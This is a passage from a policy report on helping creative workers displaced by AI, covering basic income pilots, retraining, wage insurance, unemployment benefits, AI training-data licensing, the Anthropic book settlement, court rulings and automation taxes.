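The OpenResearch trial and the two artist trials paid a limited number of people for a limited time. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the think tank AEI, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the four largest with random assignment and published employment results, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, similar to the drop in the OpenResearch trial. According to the review, even these four may not be a good guide to a permanent, universal payment.

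Someone who knows the payments will stop in 18 months has good reason to keep a job she might leave if they were for life. But an artist might instead leave her job to finish a novel in those 18 months, because the chance won't come again. So it isn't obvious whether permanent payments would have larger or smaller effects.

Trials also miss effects on people who don't get the money. If recipients accept lower fees because they can afford to, and everyone else has to match them, fees fall for both groups and a comparison shows no difference. If a payment covered all illustrators, they might undercut one another further, or turn down badly paid work and push fees up. The taxes needed to fund the payment could also change how other people work.

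### France's standing scheme for performers and film crews

France has long had special unemployment insurance for *intermittents du spectacle*, the actors, musicians, dancers and technicians who work from one short contract to the next. Someone who works 507 hours in twelve months can draw benefits for days without work over the following year, and can then qualify again. The scheme can support people throughout a career of irregular work, whereas the three trials ended after a few years.

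The cost of France's special unemployment insurance scheme for performers has been disputed for decades. In the early 2010s the national audit court estimated that benefits exceeded contributions by about €1 billion a year, roughly a third of the whole unemployment insurance deficit, for about 3% of jobseekers. Defenders replied that abolishing the scheme would save only around €300 million a year, because performers would still claim benefits under the ordinary rules. Both figures can be right, since the first measures the total cost of performers to the insurance fund and the second only the extra cost of their special treatment.

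Critics also say that producers use the scheme to keep wages down, for example by paying only for performances and leaving the insurance to cover rehearsals. If so, some of the money meant for performers subsidizes their employers.

Performers have gone on strike against attempts to tighten the rules. A 2003 reform gave people less time to work their 507 hours, and strikes forced several summer festivals, including Avignon, to cancel. Another reform led to strikes in 2014, and a settlement in 2016 restored the twelve-month period. Like the dockers who defended their pay guarantee, the performers had leverage, because a festival cannot easily go ahead without them.

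The scheme leaves out illustrators, novelists and painters, who usually have no employer to pay contributions for them. It would also give the people it covers little protection against AI. A dubbing actor who loses half her work to synthetic voices may fall below 507 hours and lose her benefits. The government extended performers' benefits when Covid-19 closed the theatres, but extending them through a lasting fall in work would raise the cost every year.

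### When nobody is buying

Artists in the Irish and New York trials still had clients, so the trials can't show how artists would use the money if demand for their work had vanished. Throsby's theory predicts that if AI drives the illustrator's earnings from drawing to nothing, she will have to work almost 27 hours at the office to make her $800, leaving about 13 for drawing. A payment of $200 a week would let her draw for 20 hours again, as she did before AI.

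So in theory, cash could restore her practice completely. But she would be drawing for herself, with no commissions and perhaps no readers. The theory assumes she would enjoy an hour of drawing just as much either way, which the case of the illustrator on full pay gave us reason to doubt. It also assumes that AI doesn't affect her office job. If she loses that too, $200 a week is far too little.

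In the Irish surveys, 26% of recipients said after one year that a lack of jobs or clients was a reason they had been unable to work in the arts, compared with 38% of the control group. The payment created few new clients, so some recipients were probably doing work that nobody had commissioned. That is good for their practice, but it doesn't show that they would keep going for decades without an audience.

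### Is it fair to pay only artists?

A payment for artists alone needs to be justified to the translator or call-centre worker who loses a job to the same technology and gets nothing. One common defence is that everyone benefits from art. The Irish figures give this some support, but the estimated value of the art to audiences was €17 million, less than a quarter of what the pilot cost the state after tax and welfare savings. Most of the measured benefit was relief for people who had been poor and anxious, and a payment might also help a translator in the same position.

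A better defence of artist-only support is that many artists fall outside ordinary unemployment insurance. Many other self-employed people do too, so this is an argument for covering everyone who works irregularly. Artists' strong wish to keep working is a reason to expect good results from paying them, but it doesn't give them a stronger claim to help than a call-centre worker with the same rent has.

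Artists may have a political advantage anyway. King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists* argues that general basic income schemes often fail because people worry about their cost and about undermining the value of work, while the Irish scheme won support well beyond the people it would pay. In Finland, support for a basic income dropped sharply once people heard about the taxes it would need. A scheme for artists could be a first step towards a wider one, or it could remove the claimants the public sympathises with most and leave the others with less support.

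Artists selected by the Irish lottery told researchers they found it difficult that other applicants got nothing. The lottery had a scientific purpose in the pilot, but in a permanent scheme it would only ration the money. Paying all 8,206 people who qualified in 2022 would have cost nearly €139 million a year before tax. When the government asked the public how to choose recipients, 47% of the 17,000 responses favoured economic need, 37.5% track record and 14% a lottery. Choosing by need would bring the scheme closer to ordinary welfare and make it harder to explain why only artists can apply.

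Any scheme for artists also has to define who counts as one, and the people most exposed to AI may not qualify. New York used a broad definition that included people who keep up traditional crafts, but it excluded purely commercial work such as wedding photography. Many of the British photographers who reported losing commissions to AI do commercial work, so a scheme with the same rule could reject some of them while paying a painter whose sales AI has not affected.

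## Retraining, wage insurance and unemployment benefits: what evaluations found

A wedding photographer who was ineligible for New York's scheme for artists might still get the help that governments offer anyone who loses a job, but that help suits laid-off employees better than freelancers. Economists also know much more about what losing a job costs an employee than about what losing clients costs a freelancer.

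### What a layoff costs

In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan compared long-serving Pennsylvania workers who had left struggling firms with similar workers who had kept their jobs. Several years later, those who had left were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Economists like to study mass layoffs because everyone at a plant loses their job when it closes, whereas someone dismissed alone may have been a poor worker.

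The loss depends heavily on when and where the layoff happens. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter calculated in 2011 that American men displaced from long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%. In a 2023 comparison of seven European countries, Antoine Bertheau and colleagues found that workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much as workers in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of them found another job.

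Ted Chiang suggested that people would fear technology less if the whole world ran like Denmark. The European comparison gives some support for this, since the same event did much less damage there. But Danish employers also hire readily, so we can't attribute the difference to benefits and training alone.

Suppose a storyboard artist at an animation studio loses a $60,000 job at 52 and eventually finds one that pays $45,000, or 25% less. If her pay never recovers, she will lose $150,000 in wages over ten years in the new job.

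### Retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the best-studied American program for displaced workers, began in 1962 to help people who lost their jobs to imports. It combined free training with extended unemployment benefits. Workers from a plant petitioned the government, and an official decided whether imports had caused the job losses.

Most evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance were discouraging. In 1981 the research firm Mathematica compared recipients with people on ordinary unemployment benefits and concluded that the programme had done little to reduce their losses, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). A 2012 evaluation found that recipients had almost caught up with their comparison group after four years. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* took the 2012 results as further proof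 of failure and urged Congress to let the programme expire.

The comparison may have been unfair, though. People who sign up for two years of training often have worse prospects than people who expect to find a job next month, and they earn little while they study. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by using the way the Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators. Assignment was more or less random, and some investigators approved more petitions than others, so similar groups of workers could get different decisions depending on which investigator handled their petition.

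Hyman found that workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than they would have if investigators had rejected them. They earned less at first, while they trained, and then much more, but the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. For the storyboard artist, $50,000 would make up a third of her loss. The estimate applies mainly to borderline petitions, since any investigator would have approved the strongest ones.

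General job training has a weaker record. In the 2010s the Labor Department ran a large randomised trial in 28 areas. Some jobseekers got only basic services such as job listings, some also got one-to-one help from staff, and some got that help and were offered money for a course. After 30 months the one-to-one help had raised earnings, but the offer of money for training had not raised them further, perhaps partly because many people in the other groups found a course elsewhere.

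Programmes that train people for vacancies in one sector, such as health care or information technology, have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviewing randomised trials in 2022, reported earnings gains of 12% to 34%, mostly because trainees moved into better-paid industries. But these programmes mainly served low-paid people without degrees, and they screened applicants for basic skills and motivation. A 34% gain would raise a $25,000 salary to $33,500, which is a large improvement for that trainee but would be a severe pay cut for the storyboard artist.

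Trials can also overstate what a programme would achieve on a large scale. If a trainee takes a vacancy that another jobseeker would have filled, the trial shows a gain even though no more people are in work. In a 2013 study in France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young jobseekers who got help in each area. They found that some of the jobs gained by those who got help would otherwise have gone to those who didn't.

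### Wage insurance

From 2002, Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the gap between the old salary and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, as long as the new job paid no more than $50,000, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. For the storyboard artist, who used to earn $60,000, it would have worked like this:

| New salary | Payment over two years | Pay lost over two years | Share of loss covered |
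|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | 17% |
| $45,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 33% |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| $52,000 | nothing | $16,000 | none |

Because payments were capped, workers with the biggest losses got back the smallest share of them. The $50,000 earnings limit also meant that, for two years, a worker could make more by taking a $50,000 job and collecting $5,000 a year from the scheme than by taking a $52,000 job.

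*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above the age limit of 50 with workers just below it. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years. NBER's summary of the study, which has the same title, mentions the concern that such payments might push people into unsuitable jobs and leave them with low wages once the payments stop. The higher total earnings suggest that this did not happen on average, at least within four years.

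The scheme also paid for itself, because people who returned to work sooner drew less in unemployment benefits and paid more tax. Few forms of support for displaced workers pay for themselves. But the workers studied were around 50 and officials had already recognised them as harmed by trade, so a 28-year-old designer might respond differently.

Wage insurance helps people who change jobs, but many creative workers stay in their trade and earn less, as most hand-loom weavers did. An illustrator whose fees have halved has no new employer or salary. A government could insure her fees instead, but clients might then offer her less, as critics say French producers do because performers have unemployment insurance. She could also overstate her losses, since there would be no employer records to check them against.

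### Covering freelancers

Unemployment insurance in the United States also leaves out many freelancers, who have no employer paying into it on their behalf.

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which paid the self-employed and others not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance until September 2021, at a cost of about $130 billion. States had to set it up within weeks, and at first applicants only had to state that they qualified. The Labor Department later estimated that about $47 billion, or 36% of the money, was paid improperly. Improper payments include honest mistakes and payments that nobody could verify, as well as fraud.

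The rules also disadvantaged people with mixed incomes. Anyone who qualified for ordinary benefits had to take those instead, however small they were. Suppose an actor had earned $6,000 in wages from a television job and $40,000 as a freelance voice artist. Her benefit was based only on the $6,000, while a colleague with no wages could claim based on all his freelance income. Congress later offered people like her an extra $100 a week. Since most creative careers mix several kinds of income, a permanent scheme would need to count them all together.

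A permanent scheme would have more time to check claims against tax returns, so its error rate should be much lower. It would still have to decide when a freelancer is out of work. During the pandemic, a theatre's closure showed that everyone who worked there had lost that work. An illustrator who gets four commissions a month instead of ten is harder to classify, and if the scheme paid her only when she had none, she would lose her benefits by accepting the four. If joining were voluntary, the people who expected to lose work would join first and premiums would soon rise.

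*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with a union. People who know the trade might judge a freelancer's claim better than a benefits office. But some members of the musicians' union complained that branches gave the recording fund's work to favourites, so someone outside the union would have to check the decisions.

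### Does the cause matter?

Several American proposals would give special help to people displaced by AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects that nobody yet knows which jobs AI will affect, and that the country doesn't need "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". It instead recommends improving ordinary unemployment insurance, which helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

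The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance strongly supports this objection. Officials rejected all 26 petitions that workers filed in the programme's first six years, because the law required proof that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of the job loss. By the 1970s trade unions were calling the programme "burial insurance". Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 officials approved 81% of petitions. The Reagan administration, which wanted to abolish the programme, approved fewer than 15% in the next two years. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers approved before then.

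Proving that AI caused a loss would be harder still. Brookings, another think tank, reports that Meta laid off 8,000 employees in May 2026 and cited a pivot to AI. That could mean AI now does their work, or that Meta wanted to spend their salaries on something else. A freelancer who doesn't know why a client left has even less evidence to show an official.

The Century Foundation suggests extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to job losses from technology without requiring proof of the cause in each case. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations, and workers would apply individually or as a group. An illustrator would then need to show only that she worked in a listed occupation and lost her job. Drawing up the list would require better data than the government has, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bipartisan effort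 in the Senate to collect it. The list would also exclude people in occupations that officials were slow to add, although it would exclude fewer people than the 1962 rules did.

Ordinary unemployment benefits are too brief for someone whose pay has fallen permanently. In *The Case for Wage Insurance*, LaLonde (2007) argued for giving more to long-serving workers because their losses last. His argument rests on the size of the loss, and a lasting fall in pay is the same hardship whether automation, a competitor or a recession caused it. It therefore seems better to base extra help on how much people lost, which wage records can show, at least for employees. This would still be consistent with the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, which recommends helping people who lose a job for any reason.

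By creating a programme specifically for people displaced by AI, a government would visibly promise that the winners will compensate the losers. Voters might accept a tax on AI companies more readily if the money went to those workers. But a government could also tax AI companies and spend the money on everyone who loses a job.

### Proposals in 2026

In October, Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), the bill would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary by state, and cover more kinds of workers. If the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, benefits could last 52 weeks instead of the usual maximum of 26.

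The extension would do little for creative workers if AI hit only their industries. American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs over four years. Even if none of the people who held those jobs had found other work, they would have added only about a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate, which was recently 4.1%. The new minimum standards would matter more to creative workers.

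Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September, would create a federal trust fund for workers and charge the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The civil rights leader Al Sharpton, who supports the bill, says it would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Such work could help young people who have never had a job and so don't qualify for unemployment insurance.

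Think tanks have also made proposals. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, plus a small cash payment to everyone that could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, call for a national standard for unemployment benefits and federal wage insurance without first settling how bad the disruption will be. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) likewise argues that uncertainty about the scale does not justify waiting. Equitable Growth's earlier paper on trade recommends help that arrives quickly, matches the size of the disruption and leaves workers a say in what they do next.

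### Retraining for which jobs?

All the evaluations of retraining took place when plenty of other jobs were available, as typing jobs were for would-be telephone operators. A displaced illustrator who retrains as a web designer or copywriter may find that AI is already doing that work too.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, examined more than 1.6 million spells of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2023, comparing trainees with similar people who only got help looking for work. Among workers from occupations that AI could affect, those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less in earnings than those who took more general training. A later version found that exposed workers' gains from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed work.

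Retraining can therefore be worthwhile even if the new job is not permanently safe from automation. If a course costs someone $10,000 in lost earnings and then adds $3,000 a quarter, she recovers her money in less than a year. The trade-displaced workers Hyman studied gained overall, even though their yearly gains eventually disappeared. But the newer study did not compare randomly assigned groups, and people who choose to train may be more determined than people who only ask for help with a job search. The most common exposed occupations in its sample were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), and leaving cashiering often raises pay. Established illustrators and screenwriters may find few jobs that are less exposed and pay as well.

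There also have to be enough of the less exposed jobs, which in the study were mostly manual, such as moving furniture and driving industrial trucks. Sperling (2026), who advised Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues in *On AI* that the government should create jobs, especially in care, instead of sending everyone an equal payment. He points out that Franklin Roosevelt chose public jobs in the 1930s although his aides told him that cheques could cost much less. Some former illustrators might be glad to work as carers, but care work would have to pay much better than it usually does to replace a $60,000 salary.

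## Paying creators for the use of their work in AI

Retraining and unemployment benefits treat a displaced illustrator like anyone else who has lost work. Many illustrators think AI companies owe them something more, because the image generators that replaced them were trained on their pictures. To build an image generator, a developer copies millions of captioned pictures and adjusts a model until it can produce similar ones from a caption. A cashier who loses her job to a self-checkout machine does not have this complaint, because the machine was not made from her work.

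### Is the complaint about rights or about money?

Suppose a company trains an image generator only on pictures that are out of copyright or that it has paid for. An illustrator's clients switch to it, and she loses her income although nobody used her work. A second company copies her whole portfolio without permission to train a program that finds scratches in car paint. She loses no commissions, but the company makes money from her pictures. If companies had to pay for the pictures they use, the second company would owe her a fee, but the first, which caused her loss of income, would owe her nothing.

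People disagree about whether training AI on creative work without permission wrongs anyone. Human artists also learn from other people's pictures, and Bahl and Rose (2026), in *Human remixes pay creatives, AI just pays shareholders*, defend fan fiction and music sampling as creative reuse. They think AI is different because it can recreate almost any style almost instantly, and because large companies can easily take work without consent, credit or payment. AI's speed affects how much the illustrator loses, but it is less clear that it gives her a right she would not have against a student who learned her style quickly. Bahl and Rose's other comparison, that Disney still pays artists when it reworks old folklore, is about who gets the money.

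Most of the British authors in the large survey wanted both permission and payment. Fair payment would satisfy someone who sees training as a question of sharing gains, but someone who thinks she has a right over her pictures also wants the power to refuse, even if refusing leaves her poorer. The distributional claim is compatible with both views, because copyright is a rule about ownership that a society can change while still using the machines.

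### Four ways to pay

With an individual licence, an AI company asks the owner of a work for permission and they agree a price. This suits a newspaper group or a record label, but it is a poor fit for an illustrator with 300 pictures online, because each picture is worth very little to the company and a lawyer would cost more than the fee.

Creators can share the cost of bargaining through a collective licence. They authorise a society to negotiate for all of them, and it sells access to everything its members have made. The American society ASCAP has done this for songwriters since 1914. It sells licences that let radio stations and bars play any song in its catalogue, estimates what they played, and pays half of the money to writers and half to music publishers. An essay on ArtsJournal proposes a similar system for AI training and suggests that licensing has the best chance of catching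 on.

A compulsory licence lets anyone use a work for a set fee, and the owner cannot refuse. The US Congress created one in 1909, when companies were copying songs onto rolls for mechanical pianos. Once a song's owner had allowed one such copy, anyone else could make copies of the song for two cents each.

A levy is a charge on a product, regardless of whose work went into it. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment since the 1960s, because people were copying music at home and nobody could track which songs they copied. France must spend a quarter of the money from its private copying levy on new work, live performance and training for artists. Bahl and Rose suggest a levy on services that generate designs, music or voiceovers, with the money going to firms that hire people to do such work.

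| | Who sets the price | Can a creator refuse? | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The owner and the company | Yes | The owner |
| Collective licence | The society and the company | Usually, by not joining | Members of the society |
| Compulsory licence | The law or an official body | No | Owners of the works |
| Levy | The law | No | Anyone the law names |

Of the four options, a levy gives creators the least control, but it is the only one that could easily pay people who own no works.

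### What Anthropic paid for

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit. Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for downloading millions of books from two pirate libraries. According to Record of Record, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on legally acquired books was lawful but refused to excuse the pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

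According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers only the company's past acquisition and copying of books. Authors can still sue over its models' output and its future conduct. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, which it says were not in the training data of any model it has released commercially. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), however, describes the copies as having been used to train Claude. If Anthropic is right, the $1.5 billion compensates authors only for how the company obtained their books, not for any use of them to train its commercial models.

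Anthropic also bought printed books, many of them second-hand, and scanned them for training, which Alsup ruled was fair use. Under his reasoning, a developer can train on a novel for the price of a used copy, and the novelist earns nothing from that sale.

Copyright owners claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books eligible for the Anthropic settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that each claimed book gets $3,127 after about $122 million is deducted for lawyers, expenses and administration. The amount is the same for a bestseller as for a book that sold a few hundred copies. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and at most $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. Unregistered books were excluded, so some authors lost their payment because their publisher had neglected to register the copyright.

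Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that authors and publishers of general and university press books split the money equally by default, while claimants for educational books had to state their shares in good faith. An author whose publishing rights have returned to her keeps everything. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million, while an author with one of those titles would get about $1,560. Many authors resent the equal split because they wrote the books. Publishers can reply that many contracts already divide money from copyright lawsuits equally, and that half is a far larger share than an author earns on each copy sold.

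According to the settlement's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026. Some will take longer. Powers (2026) reports in *Anthropic Settlement* that seven of her titles were still listed as disputed although she and her publisher agreed on the split. So it is too early to study how the money affects authors.

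### What courts have decided about training

In American law, fair use allows copying without permission for certain purposes. Judges consider, among other things, how far the new purpose differs from the original one and whether the copying harms the market for the original work. The writers who sued in Alsup's case argued that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

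Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison. He thought a flood of AI-written books could often harm authors enough to make the training unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of such harm. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts of their cases, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out. Chhabria's argument comes closest to making displacement itself a copyright violation, but it would not apply to a company that trained only on works it had licensed, even if that company put many illustrators out of work.

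The first appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026. A start-up called ROSS had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, whose writers had copied many of the questions from summaries in Westlaw, a rival service. ROSS advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw. The judges held that its use of the summaries was not fair use, and Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". An illustrator could argue that image generators also compete for the buyers of the work they learned from. However, ROSS's search engine only returned passages from existing court opinions, whereas an image generator makes new pictures, and the judges stressed that ROSS was not generative AI. Lawyers expect to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's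 *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Some writers objected to the decision, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls a disservice to fair use.

The next big test may be the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights owners, told the court in October that a market for training licences now exists, so a developer that trains without a licence deprives owners of income. Judges Alsup and Chhabria had both rejected similar arguments. The argument is circular, because owners lose licence fees only if the law already entitles them to charge. But if the New York court accepts it, each new licensing deal will strengthen the case for requiring developers to buy licences. According to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, American courts had still not settled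 the question by 5 November.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model did not store Getty's pictures and so was not an illegal copy. Getty appealed, but the appeal will leave some UK questions about AI and copyright unanswered, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

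A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. The ruling protects songwriters whose lyrics a model reproduces, but it would not help a jingle writer whose clients now use AI to generate new jingles.

### Deals between companies

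Some AI companies have paid without a court order. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper owner News Corp more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. The publisher HarperCollins let a technology company train on some of its older non-fiction for three years, at $5,000 a title. Authors could refuse, and those who agreed got half the fee. In late 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Suno, another music generator. Both labels agreed to launch licensed services with the companies they had sued.

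HarperCollins asked its authors whether their books could be used in AI and told them how much they would be paid. News Corp's journalists had no such choice, since a newspaper generally owns what its staff write. The record labels said that musicians could choose whether to take part, but did not publish how much each would earn.

### What governments propose

Britain has consulted on copyright and AI for five years without deciding. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, considered four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, a broad exception for training, and an exception that creators could opt out of. The government had preferred the opt-out but abandoned it after opposition from musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John. Copying for commercial training in Britain therefore still requires a licence,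 according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), though the Getty case suggests a developer can avoid needing one by training abroad.

A House of Lords committee wants licensing to come first, according to DLA Piper (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the government's report left open an exception with a payment set by law, and that the government planned a pilot licensing platform for summer 2026. In August the government answered Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a duty to disclose training data. It said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work. In October the chair of a Commons committee wrote to ask which minister was now responsible and what the government was doing about collective licensing for small creators (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

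Australia may be heading towards the opt-out that Britain dropped. Its government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025, but a year later a leaked plan proposed one with an opt-out for creators, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The EU has had an opt-out rule for commercial text and data mining since 2019. Such a rule treats illustrators who have never heard of it as having agreed. Opting out also takes effort, and pictures spread to websites their makers don't control. In March 2026 the European Parliament made non-binding recommendations for fair payment, disclosure of training data and a new licensing market, according to LexBlog (2026).

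The most radical proposal comes from India, where in December 2025 a government committee proposed a compulsory licence covering everything that AI companies can lawfully access. Creators could not refuse, officials would set the fee as a share of the companies' revenue, and a single body would collect and distribute it. The licence would also apply to companies that train their models abroad but sell in India. The committee promised a second paper within two months but had not published it by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

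A Delhi judge, ruling on a news agency's case against OpenAI, disagreed with the committee. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge thought that blocking ChatGPT would harm its Indian users, and that AI development would not be viable if companies needed licences from many sources. The difficulty of getting many licences is a good argument against individual licensing, but a weak one against the committee's plan, under which companies would need only one.

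### One star and 99 ordinary creators

Suppose an AI company pays $100,000 a year into a fund for 100 illustrators. It used pictures by one star 505 times and pictures by each of the other 99 five times, for 1,000 uses in all. AI has cost the star nothing, but 25 of the others have each lost $4,000 in commissions, a total of $100,000.

| Payment rule | The star | Each of the 25 who lost work | Each of the other 74 | Losses covered |
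|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share of use | $50,500 | $500 | $500 | 12.5% |
| By share of use, at most $10,000 each | $10,000 | $909 | $909 | 23% |
| Equal per person | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 25% |
| By loss | nothing | $4,000 | nothing | 100% |

Paying everyone equally doubles what an ordinary illustrator gets but leaves three quarters of the losses uncovered, because most of the money goes to people who lost nothing. Paying people according to what they lost would cover all the losses, but the fund would have to find out who lost work to AI, and illustrators often don't know themselves. A cap on each person's payment is a practical compromise. Britain already caps its payments to authors for library loans at £6,600 a year each.

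If the star can license her pictures alone for $50,500, she will leave any voluntary fund that offers her $1,000. The remaining $49,500 then gives the others $500 each, the same as they would have received under payment by use. Equal payment therefore requires a law that keeps her in the fund, and she may resent that law as much as the American recording musicians resented seeing their royalties go to other people.

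Payment by share of use also requires a way to measure use. A streaming service can count plays, but training on a picture slightly changes a vast number of settings in a model, and nobody can reliably say how much that picture contributed to a later image. The Anthropic settlement avoided the problem by paying the same amount for each book. A permanent scheme that paid for each work would reward people for uploading thousands of quick pictures, and the fraud involving AI music suggests that some people would do this.

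### Objections and replies

**The payments are too small.** An author who split the Anthropic settlement with her publisher gets about $1,560 for a book, once. If ten AI companies each paid the same, she would have $15,600, roughly what the storyboard artist in the earlier example loses every year. A levy would have to be very large to pay more. If one raised €1 billion a year and divided it equally among the EU's 1.79 million artists and writers, each would receive about €560. Paying them all what Irish artists get would cost about €30 billion a year.

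Supporters can reply that a licence fee pays for the use of a work and was never meant to replace a creator's income. I think that is right, but it means even a perfect licensing system would leave displacement to other policies.

**Licence fees go to copyright owners.** The storyboard artist drew as an employee, so the studio owns her drawings. If an AI company licensed them, the studio that dismissed her would collect the fee. According to ArtsJournal, the loudest defenders of copyright include the record labels and film studios that have long exploited artists. A law can change how the money is split. In the US, performers receive half of the royalty on digital plays, including 5% of the total for session musicians and backing singers. A similar rule for AI licences could pay the people who made a work as well as its owner.

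Newcomers who have never published any work have nothing to license, so neither stronger copyright nor a fairer split would help them. A levy could pay for apprenticeships, much as France uses part of its copying levy to train artists.

**Strong copyright helps large companies.** If training requires a licence for every work, the richest developers can afford the licences and small ones can't, so creators could end up with fewer, more powerful buyers. Owners of huge catalogues would also gain an advantage over individual artists. A collective or compulsory licence avoids most of these problems, especially if the fee is a share of revenue, because a start-up with few sales would owe little. But creators would give up some or all of their power to refuse the use of their work.

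Copyright doesn't protect style, so anyone may paint in another artist's manner. ArtsJournal argues that copyright therefore can't protect what AI imitates best. The artist Karla Ortiz, who felt that companies were trading on her reputation, would have a claim over copies of her pictures but probably not over new ones that look like hers. Extending copyright to style would help her, but it would also let a large studio sue a young illustrator for drawing like one of its artists.

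**Developers can train models without the work.** If fees rose far enough, companies could use out-of-copyright pictures, pictures they commissioned and owned, or images made by other models. Illustrators would then have the consent they asked for but no fees, and their clients would keep using AI image generators. A levy on AI services would still raise money, because it doesn't depend on whose work a company used.

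But a levy that doesn't depend on use is harder to defend as something owed to artists in particular. Bahl and Rose argue that generative AI is built on the output of all workers. If that is the reason for paying, office workers whose emails and manuals went into the training data also have a claim, and perhaps so does everyone who has written anything online.

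## Taxing automation and sharing ownership of its gains

If everyone whose writing went into the training data has a claim on AI companies, a tax that funds a universal benefit would meet that claim more simply than any licence. Governments could also tax machines to discourage employers from replacing people with them. American taxes may currently encourage this replacement.

### Whether taxes favour machines

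Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the American tax system leads firms to automate too much because it taxes labour heavily and equipment lightly. According to Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, which criticises their work, they estimate that labour has borne an effective rate of about 25% over the past 40 years, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from about 15% in the 1990s to about 5%. Brookings' *Does the U.S. tax code favor automation?* puts the rate on labour above 28.5%. Equipment is taxed less than labour partly because of bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct much of a machine's price from its taxable profit at once instead of over the machine's life.

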